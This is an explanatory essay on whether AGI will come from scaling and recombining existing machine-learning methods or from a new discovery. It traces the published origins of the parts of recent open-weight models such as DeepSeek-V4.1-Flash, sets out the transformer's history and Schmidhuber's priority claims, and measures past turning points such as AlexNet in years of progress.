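# Will AGI come from existing machine learning methods or from a break with them?

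## What would count as a break with existing machine learning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about both when it will arrive and what it will consist of. Some expect engineers to build it from methods already in textbooks and conference proceedings, by scaling them up, combining them in new ways and tuning the result. Others expect it to need a kind of algorithm that nobody has yet found. The answer affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a company can plan the scaling of a known method but not a discovery. It also affects safety research, because studying the dangers of AGI in advance requires some idea of what kind of system it will be.

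"Existing methods" here mainly means the methods used to build large language models (LLMs), the systems that run today's chatbots and coding agents.

### How developers build an LLM

In machine learning, the programmer chooses a family of possible functions and uses an optimization procedure to find a good one, rather than writing the program's rules by hand. Cold Takes' *Supplement to why AI alignment could be hard* illustrates this with the simplest case, fitting a straight line to data. The function y = ax + b has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, a and b, and the procedure looks for the values that minimize the squared difference between the predictions and the data.

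A neural network is a much more flexible function of the same general sort. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on the result. A large LLM has many billions of these weights, and no formula gives the best values directly. Developers therefore use gradient descent. They measure the network's error on a batch of examples, calculate which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, move every weight a little in that direction, and repeat. Almost all leading LLMs use the transformer, a 2017 design for arranging the units. Its central operation, attention, calculates how much each earlier word in a text should count in interpreting the current one. The previous leading design for language, long short-term memory (LSTM), processed a text in order and kept a running summary.

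Training begins with pretraining, in which the network receives an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of instructions and good responses, and train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. These later stages used to be a small addition to pretraining. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says they have started to match and even overtake pretraining in the amount of computation they use.

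After training, developers freeze the model's weights. They can still get better answers by letting the model use more computation on each one, to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning or to produce several solutions and search among them. The model can also look up documents and run other software.

### A break in methods and a break in the trend

Someone who predicts a "break" on the way to AGI may mean a break in methods, where the system rests on ideas absent from the earlier literature, or a break in the trend, where measured capability departs sharply from what past progress predicted. Either can happen without the other, because existing ideas can produce a jump in capability and a new idea may not.

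| | Capability stays near its past trend | Capability departs sharply from its past trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing methods** | Successive LLMs before the reasoning models of 2024 | The reasoning models of 2024 and after |
| **New methods** | The transformer, on one estimate of its effect | No agreed case in AI; hypothetically, the discovery of a single simple algorithm for general intelligence |

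The reasoning models are LLMs that developers trained, with heavy use of reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Although reinforcement learning was already decades old, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a break in the trend of AI progress at about the time these models appeared. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics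 and programming, where computers can check answers and so give reinforcement learning the most feedback, so the break may not extend to capabilities in general.

The transformer is the usual example of a new design on a fairly smooth trend, though its place in the table is debatable. A new method can be measured by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computation it needs to match an old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a median estimate of 7.2 for the transformer, equal to nearly two years of the field's ordinary algorithmic progress. That is a lot for one paper but hardly a break, though the uncertainty is wide (3.3 to 45.7). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain grows with the amount of computation, and that at 2023 levels, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the computation needed 352-fold.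 If that is right, a method can be a modest improvement on the machines of the year it is published, with no visible jump, and an enormous one on the machines of a few years later.

The remaining cell, where new methods bring a sudden jump, is what many people mean by a breakthrough. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for what it implies about AI, calls the reasoning behind this scenario the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find the algorithm for it in very few steps, perhaps one, and each step would be worth a great deal. If they have not yet found the algorithm, its discovery should produce a jump. If they already have it in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), what remains is mostly to accumulate hardware, which would more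 naturally give steady progress. AI Impacts considers the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet jumps in technology are rare. Still, the argument explains why people so often associate the two senses of "break", since anyone who believes in one undiscovered algorithm has a reason to expect both.

### Where existing methods end

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), coined the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 per cent and said nobody had a convincing argument against it, but he did not claim it was the likely outcome.

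He had practical reasons to focus on prosaic AGI. If AGI will be prosaic, researchers already know roughly what they will have to align and can start at once. Waiting would gain them little, because building such a system would teach them engineering details but probably leave the alignment problem about as hard as before. He also thought that AGI was more likely to be prosaic if it comes soon, which is when early safety work is worth most.

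Christiano's definition allows more novelty than it may seem to. He counted the choice of network architecture and optimization method among the details still to learn, and the transformer did not appear until the following year. The transformer was not a break by his definition, because it offered a better way to arrange a neural network but no new account of intelligence. Someone who requires every idea in the system to have been published already could call it a break.

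Genewein and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere, between evolutions of the current approach and paradigm shifts. An evolution extends today's training of large transformers, for instance with a longer memory or with continual learning (lasting learning from experience after the main training). They count a topic as an evolution if a very large and active research community is already working on it with the biggest models. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimization procedure, and they consider such shifts close to impossible to predict.

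Deciding what counts as a break takes a lot of judgement, as Mamba shows. Mamba is a sequence architecture that processes text without the transformer's attention. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation attention needs grows with the square of the length. Genewein and colleagues discuss Mamba among the evolutions, although replacing the transformer's central operation sounds like a change of architecture, and so like a paradigm shift. Their choice can be defended because Mamba is still a neural network, developers still train it by gradient descent to predict text, and plenty of people work on it. But the last reason makes the classification depend partly on how many people work on an idea, so a proposal could pass from "shift" to "evolution" merely by becoming popular.

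A paradigm shift can also occur without a break in methods. Genewein and colleagues list several possible shifts, including analog computing, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and networks of spiking neurons, which imitate the pulses of biological nerve cells. Researchers have published on analog computing and spiking networks for decades, and pretraining by reinforcement learning would use an old technique at a new stage of training. An AGI built in one of these ways would look very different from a current LLM, but a well-read engineer today might already know every method in it.

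People can agree that AGI will come from machine learning but disagree about whether it will come from *existing* machine learning. Steven Byrnes, for example, expects AGI to use learning algorithms like those of the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* he classes such an AGI as machine learning, because scaled-up learning algorithms would be at its centre, but he also holds that those algorithms have yet to be invented.

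### Measuring a jump in years

For breaks in the trend there is at least a unit. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that one advance delivers, less the years that actually went by:

discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record

On an imaginary translation test, the best score has been rising by 3 points a year. The record stood at 40 two years ago, and a new system scores 82. At the old rate, that 42-point gain would have taken 14 years. It took two, so the discontinuity is 12 years. If the system had scored 46, the discontinuity would be zero, however unusual its design. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses multiples instead of points. If a quantity doubles every year, an eightfold gain is three years of progress.

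AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large." It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that there was a clear earlier trend.

Whether a result counts as a break depends on what one measures and how one draws the earlier trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling pictures, got 16.4 per cent of them wrong, when every entrant in the two previous years had got at least 25 per cent wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, that improvement equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate if measured by the error rate itself, four if measured by its logarithm and six if measured by its reciprocal, though the earlier trend covered only two years. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability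 has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, and that calling a model a "big leap" is therefore partly a claim about the measure.

Ten years is also a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years, so an advance could transform the industry and still fall far below the threshold.

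In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points higher on a combined index of benchmarks than the company's previous best model, released two months earlier. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay that read the scores off Anthropic's chart, estimates that such a gain used to take roughly six months. The discontinuity was therefore about four months, but many observers still found the model alarming. Outsiders can't tell which row of the table it belongs in, because Anthropic credited the gain to human research and withheld the details. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend.

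A trend can also bend without any single jump, in which case the years-of-progress measure shows little. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines such a change in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI itself. If that is right, the trend broke mainly because of extra research labour, whatever methods that labour produced.

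### Which AGI

The answer depends on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods, left unchanged, will not reach even that level, but they expect evolved versions of those methods to supply at least some of what is missing. Existing methods could be enough to match the median person but not to meet a stricter definition that requires the level of the best experts in every field.

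Some definitions of AGI settle part of the dispute before any evidence is considered. If AGI only has to produce the work that people produce, the definition allows any method. But if it must also keep learning from experience, as an employee does, a model whose weights never change after training may fail by definition, and current methods would need some addition.

A definition of AGI that requires human-level performance on every task can make gradual progress look like a jump. A system meets it only when its last weakness disappears, and by then it will already be well past human level in most other respects. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which can't be allowed on the roads until they are good enough at every part of driving. By that point they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when the cars become common,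 though the skill had been growing for years. AI Impacts doubts that this produces many real jumps, since people usually work alongside a new technology before it can replace them.

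## Where the parts of today's leading models were first published

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lets anyone download its models' weights and publishes long technical reports on how it built them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) cites a source for most of the methods it reuses and names the ones it introduces, so readers can trace the parts of a nearly leading LLM through the literature. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) details the designs that the model keeps from the previous generation.

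The model is a transformer with 552 billion parameters in its main network. DeepSeek reports that it scores 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek concedes that the best closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) are still ahead on the hardest problems.

### Twelve parts

The table lists twelve parts of the model. Choosing a first publication is partly subjective, since nearly every entry has precursors. The last column gives roughly how many years passed between publication and most leading LLMs using the idea in some form. For ideas already in OpenAI's first GPT, the count ends in 2018, the year of that model. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

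| Part | What it does | First publication | Form in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Years until standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Supplies the main training task | Shannon, 1948; with a neural network, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000 | Same task, on 45 trillion tokens of text and images | 70 (18 from the neural version) |
| Backpropagation | Calculates how each weight affects the error | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Essentially unchanged | 48 |
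| Attention | Weighs the relevance of other words | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 | Compressed Sparse Attention 2, 2026 | 4 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, so that very deep networks can learn | He and colleagues, 2015 | Single-Pass mHC, 2026 | 3 |
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range | Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015 | RMSNorm, 2019 | 3 |
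| Mixture of experts | Divides the work among many sub-networks | Jacobs and colleagues, 1991; with only a few active at a time in a large language model, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | DeepSeekMoE, 2024: one shared expert and 6 of 384 others for each token | 34 (8 from the 2017 version) |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the words | Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2015 | Rotary encoding, 2021 | 3 |
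| Optimizer | Turns the calculated gradients into changes of the weights | Polyak, 1964, for gradient descent with momentum | Muon, 2024, for most weights | 54 (2 for Muon, among open models) |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | Makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely | Williams, 1992 | GRPO, 2024 | 31 |
| Learning from human preferences | Turns people's judgements into a training signal | Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011; with deep networks, Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | A model that grades answers against written criteria, 2026 | 12 (6 from the 2017 version) |
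| Distillation | Trains one model to imitate another | Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006 | On-policy distillation, 2024 | 18 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Has the model write out intermediate steps | Ling and colleagues, 2017; by prompting alone, Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Reasoning of adjustable length, learned by reinforcement, 2026 | 8 (3 from the 2022 version) |

Backpropagation and next-word prediction took decades to be used in models like today's, mainly because computers were slow and digital text was scarce. The parts published in 2014 and 2015 took three or four years. By then researchers had fast graphics processors and could immediately use anything that made deep networks easier to train.

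The general ideas are much older than the forms DeepSeek uses. Nine of the twelve parts appear in the model in a version from 2021 or later, so whether the model consists of "old" methods depends on how closely one looks. The optimizer is a good example. Ordinary gradient descent with momentum keeps a running sum of recent gradients and moves the weights along it. For a layer whose weights form a matrix, that sum is also a matrix, M, which mathematicians can factor as

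M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe directions and Σ holds the size of the change in each direction. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same size, so the network also learns from the weaker ones. Because exact factoring is slow, Muon approximates the result by repeating a cheap calculation:

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each round changes a size s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. DeepSeek runs eight rounds with coefficients that push the sizes quickly towards 1, then two with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which hold them there. (At s = 1 the sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.)

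The Muon optimizer combines momentum, which dates from 1964, with Newton-Schulz iterations, which are older still, but the optimizer itself was new when Keller Jordan and collaborators presented it in a 2024 blog post. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had trained a trillion-parameter model with a modified version of Muon. DeepSeek adopted Muon for its V4 models in 2026.

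### What DeepSeek added

Most of the new parts in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduce the computation or memory needed to process long texts. Each layer of a transformer normally stores a set of numbers for every token so that later tokens can attend to it. At a million tokens, this store becomes a bottleneck. Compressed Sparse Attention 2 lets layers share it. Only 4 of the 40 layers make their own full-length store, and most of the others also reuse an earlier layer's selection of which tokens to attend to. DeepSeek also used a second design, the Causal Encoder-Decoder, which calculates the store for the upper half of the network from the output of the lower half. Most of a prompt then has to pass through only 20 layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to process it. Together with a coarser number format, these designs reduce the full-length store to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter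 of what the comparable V4 model needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier work behind both designs. The Causal Encoder-Decoder builds on a 2024 proposal called YOCO. Other groups had already published ways to share the store or the choice of tokens between layers. DeepSeek's contribution was to do both while also compressing the store in other ways.

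The residual connection shows how far such a chain of modifications can run. In its 2015 form, a layer F takes an input x and passes on x + F(x). A later design, hyper-connections, widened the single stream x into several parallel streams, X, and let the network learn how to mix them:

next X = BX + C·F(AX)

Here A selects what the layer reads, C spreads its output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. In the V4 models, it therefore required B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to 1. Such a matrix can't amplify the signal, however many layers are stacked. DeepSeek enforced this with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, published in 1967, which rescales the rows and columns in turn. In V4.1, each layer also uses the A calculated one layer earlier, which halves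 the memory traffic for this step with almost no loss of quality.

DeepSeek used no new algorithms after pretraining. It credits essentially all the gains from this later stage to larger, more varied and more easily checked training tasks, which its models helped to write. A list of parts omits both these tasks and the millions of simulated computers on which the model trained. A laboratory that had every method in the table but lacked these tasks and simulated computers could not have built the model.

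None of DeepSeek's additions is a new idea about how intelligence works, so the model is prosaic by Christiano's definition. Many of the additions may also be replaceable. DeepSeek introduced Heavily Compressed Attention as one of the main novelties of V4, then dropped it in V4.1, released later the same year. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both score 65.6 per cent on one hard mathematics test, though K3 uses a different kind of attention in most layers, a different modification of the residual connections, and no position encoding. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of an experimental model that Moonshot had released the year before. He considers all the changed components except the residual design to be efficiency measures. Kimi (2026) puts the combined effect of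 the new architecture, training and data at about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. The DeepSeek and Moonshot models share the older core, a large neural network that learns to predict text by gradient descent and then learns to reason by reinforcement.

### How the transformer was assembled

The transformer was largely a recombination of existing methods. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it as a machine translation system in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017).

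The leading translation systems of the time used one recurrent network, usually an LSTM, to read the source sentence and another to write the translation. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le published this design in 2014. The basic version compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. Attention began as an addition to this recurrent design. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced it, also in 2014, so that the second network could use every source word, weighted by its relevance to the next word of the translation.

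By early 2017 most of the transformer's other pieces were also in print. Several groups had built models in which the words of a text attend to one another, a method now called self-attention. The Adam optimizer was published in 2014, residual connections in 2015 and layer normalization in 2016. A month before the transformer paper, Facebook published a rival translation system that marked word positions with learned numbers. The closest precursor was a 2016 model by Parikh, Täckström, Das and Uszkoreit, which predicted whether one sentence follows from another using attention and small feed-forward networks, without recurrence. Jakob Uszkoreit also co-wrote the transformer paper.

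The team's boldest step was to remove recurrence entirely. An LSTM has to finish with one word before it can start on the next, so a longer text means more steps in sequence. Self-attention compares all the words at once, which suits graphics processors, and any word can draw on any other directly. For each word the network calculates a query q, a key k and a value v, each a list of numbers. The output for a word is a weighted average of the values:

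output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where the weights w = softmax(q·kᵢ / √d)

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and d is the number of entries in the query q. Dot-product scores were already in use, but dividing them by √d was new. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score q·k has variance d. For large d, some scores would be so big that the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word and learning would almost stop. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. The model in "Attention Is All You Need" also ran several smaller attention operations side by side ("multi-head" attention). Attention alone ignores word order, so the model added a fixed pattern of sine waves to mark positions.

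"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) added only a scaling factor, parallel attention heads, a position code and the decision to do without recurrence. Its model beat the best earlier systems on a standard English–German translation test by more than two points, using a fraction of their training compute. Later estimates of its efficiency gain range from several-fold to several hundred-fold. Any well-read specialist in early 2017 knew most of the ingredients, but hardly anyone expected that removing the recurrent network would improve translation.

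### The textbook test

If leading models come from methods already in textbooks, an old textbook should describe many of a new model's parts. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has been the standard general textbook since 1995. *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, became the standard text on neural networks in 2016. The count below generously credits a book with next-word prediction if it describes predicting words from how often they follow one another, and with residual connections if it describes any connection that skips layers. A stricter count might be one or two lower for each book.

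| Book | Parts in print by then, of twelve | Parts the book explains | What the book covers or lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 1st edition, 1995 | 5 | 2 | Has next-word prediction and backpropagation |
| Russell and Norvig, 2nd edition, 2003 | 5 | 3 | Adds policy gradients |
| Russell and Norvig, 3rd edition, 2010 | 6 | 3 | No further parts |
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016 | 11 | 9 | Lacks position encoding, human preferences and chain-of-thought |
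| Russell and Norvig, 4th edition, 2020 | 12 | 8 | Lacks mixture of experts, human preferences, distillation and chain-of-thought |

The 2020 book scores lower than *Deep Learning* (2016) because it covers all of AI and gives deep learning only a few chapters. It does describe the transformer, which came out after *Deep Learning*.

A quarter of the parts of a leading 2026 model had been published by 2010, and three-quarters by 2016. This is fairly good support for the view that the ingredients arrive early, at least over ten years. But a reader in 2016 would have had no good reason to pick out the nine parts published by then. *Deep Learning* treats attention in a short passage on translation, as an aid to recurrent networks. It mentions the main policy-gradient method in a discussion of how to train networks that contain random choices, and otherwise says little about reinforcement learning.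 Most of its final third covers research topics that play no part in an LLM, such as Boltzmann machines, a type of network that learns a probability distribution. Nor could a reader have learned from the book that predicting the next word, with enough data and computation, would produce a system that writes software.

### Schmidhuber's claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who developed the LSTM with his student Sepp Hochreiter, argues that many of the field's central ideas were in print by about 1991, often in his own group's work. He makes this case in essays including *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990–1991* (2019) and *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). By his account, his group's work included a form of the transformer, pretraining deep networks by prediction, and distilling one network into another. He also traces residual connections to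 Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, which analysed why the training signal fades in deep networks.

His claim about the transformer is the most interesting one, and it has a precise mathematical basis. In 1991 he described a network that programs the "fast weights" of a second network as it goes along. At each step it produces two lists of numbers, which in today's terms are a key k and a value v, and adds their product to a weight matrix W:

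Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Applying W to a query q gives Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), a sum of the earlier values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is the transformer's attention formula without the softmax. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) sets out the equivalence.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose 1986 paper with Rumelhart and Williams made backpropagation famous, agrees that others invented it first. In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he said that press reports crediting him with the invention are wrong. He sees the paper's contribution as showing that the method learns useful internal representations. Ian Goodfellow disputed a similar claim about generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete, arguing that Schmidhuber's earlier system had a different training objective. Yann LeCun,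 another pioneer of deep learning, told the *New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber claims credit he doesn't deserve.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 1991 network was the transformer in any practical sense. The transformer's softmax lets it concentrate on one word out of thousands, whereas a fixed-size matrix like the 1991 network's blurs its contents as it fills up. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article, explains that if a memory's keys are 128 numbers long, some keys must overlap after 128 tokens, and the network can no longer recover each value cleanly. Nobody in 1991 had the computers to find out what such a network could do at scale, and there is little sign that the 2017 team started from it.

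Even so, recent models have moved towards Schmidhuber's version. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot introduced in October 2025, keeps a fixed-size matrix of this kind. Before it writes a new value, it subtracts what the matrix already returns for that key. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed this correction for these networks in 2021, and it goes back to a learning rule from 1960. Kimi Delta Attention also learns what to forget, and the computation per token stays the same however long the text grows. According to Raschka, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3's text network use it, and the other 24 use a form of ordinary attention, which can look up exact words.

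If Schmidhuber is right, a major ingredient of today's models was published more than a quarter of a century before anyone used it at scale. For the dispute over AGI, that delay matters more than who deserves the credit. It lends some support to the view that AGI's ingredients are already in print, but it also suggests that they would be hard to identify.

### From today's models to AGI

Today's best models consist of previously published parts, but this is weak evidence that AGI will too. The table starts with a finished model and works backwards, and almost any invention has precursors if its parts are described generally enough. Even if someone discovered a truly new learning algorithm in 2030, historians would soon find earlier papers that resemble it.

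A fairer test is to pick an earlier date and count the parts that had already been published. By the end of 2013, seven of the twelve had. The other five, which are attention, residual connections, normalization between layers, position encoding and chain-of-thought reasoning, appeared over the next four years. An expert who said in 2013 that the methods for a 2026 model already existed would have been wrong about those five, including attention, the defining part of the transformer. The same expert in 2018 would have been right about all twelve general ideas, though not about most of their present forms. The history therefore supports the existing-methods view fairly well if AGI arrives within a few years, but much less if it is fifteen years away.

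The forward view also includes the ideas that were never widely adopted. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes on AI, compiled a bibliography of some ninety papers on limiting how steeply the computation for a transformer's attention rises as texts get longer. Some added a memory, some changed the mathematics to avoid comparing every pair of words, and others compared only a selection of words. In mid-2023 he judged that none had replaced the standard design in more than a few niches. He also cited a 2021 comparison of many modifications to the transformer, which found smaller gains than their inventors had reported.

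Three years later, leading open models use methods related to those in several papers on that list. The list includes the 2021 paper by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber and the 2020 Longformer paper, which combined a sliding window over nearby words with wider attention for a few words. Every layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such a window, 128 tokens wide. In 2023, an expert had already listed the useful ideas, but alongside dozens of others that looked about as promising, and he reasonably concluded at the time that none of them mattered much.

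Publishing an idea is not enough to make it useful. Researchers also have to learn that it matters, which may take a large experiment, and find the other parts it works with, when there are far more possible combinations than parts. Every part of AGI could already have been published by 2026, and building it could still depend on a realization that nobody had in 2026. AGI would then arrive without a break in methods, but nobody could have planned when.

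### Methods the laboratories keep secret

All this evidence comes from companies that publish their methods, which the makers of the strongest models mostly don't do. Their models could therefore contain parts that no outsider has seen. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that processes text by a hidden procedure, which may involve more than one language model and other components.

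The main reason to think the secrets are modest is that open-weight models (those anyone can download) are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and that the gap in capability is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek estimated that its largest V4 model was three to six months behind on reasoning. If closed companies had a secret worth years of progress, competitors without it should be years behind.

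Open models' lag looks longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, on a test of finding errors in mathematical papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 per cent of the errors and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5 per cent. Even with their answers pooled, six open-weight models found fewer distinct errors than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

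A short lag also doesn't show that the methods themselves have spread. A competitor may reach the same score with a different method, more computation, or training on text the closed model wrote, which passes on some of the skill but not the procedure behind it. The comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any method a company has so far used only internally. The lag is therefore better evidence that rivals can soon find an equivalent than that they find the same method.

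Companies quickly adopt methods that others publish. In August, *Motif 3* (2026) described a model with a modified form of the residual design DeepSeek used in V4. In November, Moonshot replaced the 24 ordinary attention layers of Kimi K3 with a sparse attention design from DeepSeek, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) combined the same design with Kimi Delta Attention in a model for text and images. Most of these parts were about a year old or younger when another company adopted them, whereas mixture of experts took 34 years to become standard.

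Closed companies may have a more durable advantage in their user feedback than in their methods. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Nathan Lambert's AI research newsletter Interconnects, suggests that they could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on this feedback. Competitors can learn about reinforcement learning from textbooks, but they can't collect as much feedback without hundreds of millions of users.

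## Whether machine learning has had an identifiable turning point

Publication dates show when the parts of today's models became available, but people who expect a break on the way to AGI usually mean a more dramatic event, one after which the field was plainly different. The five popular candidates since 2012 are AlexNet, the transformer, GPT-3 together with the scaling laws of the same year, ChatGPT, and the first reasoning models. If each depended on a new idea, the next turning point probably will too, but if they came from applying old ideas at a larger scale, AGI might as well.

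Almost any of the five can look decisive in hindsight, so this section applies four tests. To pass the novelty test, the system must have depended on a method absent from the earlier literature. To pass the results test, the event must have been worth at least two years of progress at the earlier rate, beyond the time that had passed. (Two years is lenient. AI Impacts requires ten before it calls a discontinuity substantial, and none of the five comes near that.) What most researchers in the area worked on should also have changed within about three years, and experts should have recognized the event's importance within about a year.

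| Event | New idea | Jump in results | Change in research | Recognition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Barely: one recent training trick | Yes: three to six years | Yes, within two years | Yes, within weeks |
| Transformer, 2017 | Mostly a recombination | No: about one year | Yes, over about three years | Limited |
| GPT-3 and scaling laws, 2020 | No new component | On some tests, but not in prediction error | Partly, and slowly | Partly |
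| ChatGPT, 2022 | No | No | Yes, within months | Yes, mainly from the public |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | A known combination at a new scale | About ten months on a general index, far more in mathematics | Yes, within about six months | Partly |

None of the five passes every test. AlexNet comes closest, and its weak point is novelty.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Contestants' programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's five best guesses.

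Most of AlexNet's methods were old. It was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image to detect the same pattern anywhere in it. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a network of this kind by 1980, and Yann LeCun's group trained one by backpropagation in 1989. AlexNet's units passed on positive inputs unchanged and turned negative ones into zero, a rule that Fukushima used in 1969 and several groups revived between 2009 and 2011. Its training set included shifted and mirrored copies of images, which researchers had long used to get more training data. AlexNet was trained on graphics processors, which Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory had already used to train convolutional networks. In 2011 they won a contest in recognizing traffic signs, making fewer errors than human volunteers.

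The Toronto team's most important addition was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Hinton's group had released it only in July 2012, about three months before the contest results. The team also invented a way for neighbouring filters to damp each other, which later designers found they could leave out. They split the network between two graphics cards because neither had enough memory for all of it. The finished network had 60 million weights and took five or six days to train. Nobody had trained such a large convolutional network on so many photographs before.

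The winning error rates were 28.2 per cent in 2010, 25.8 in 2011 and 16.4 in 2012. How many years of progress the last step represents depends on the scale:

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress at the earlier rate | Less the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
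| Reciprocal of the error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These figures are less certain than they look, because the earlier rate comes from only two contests. The 16.4 per cent also comes from averaging five networks. One network alone got 18.2 per cent wrong, which would reduce the jump on the plain error scale from 2.9 years to 2.2. But the 2012 runner-up, which used the older methods, got 26.2 per cent wrong, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If those methods had stalled, the rate of 2.4 points a year overstates their progress, and AlexNet's lead was equivalent to more years of progress than the table shows.

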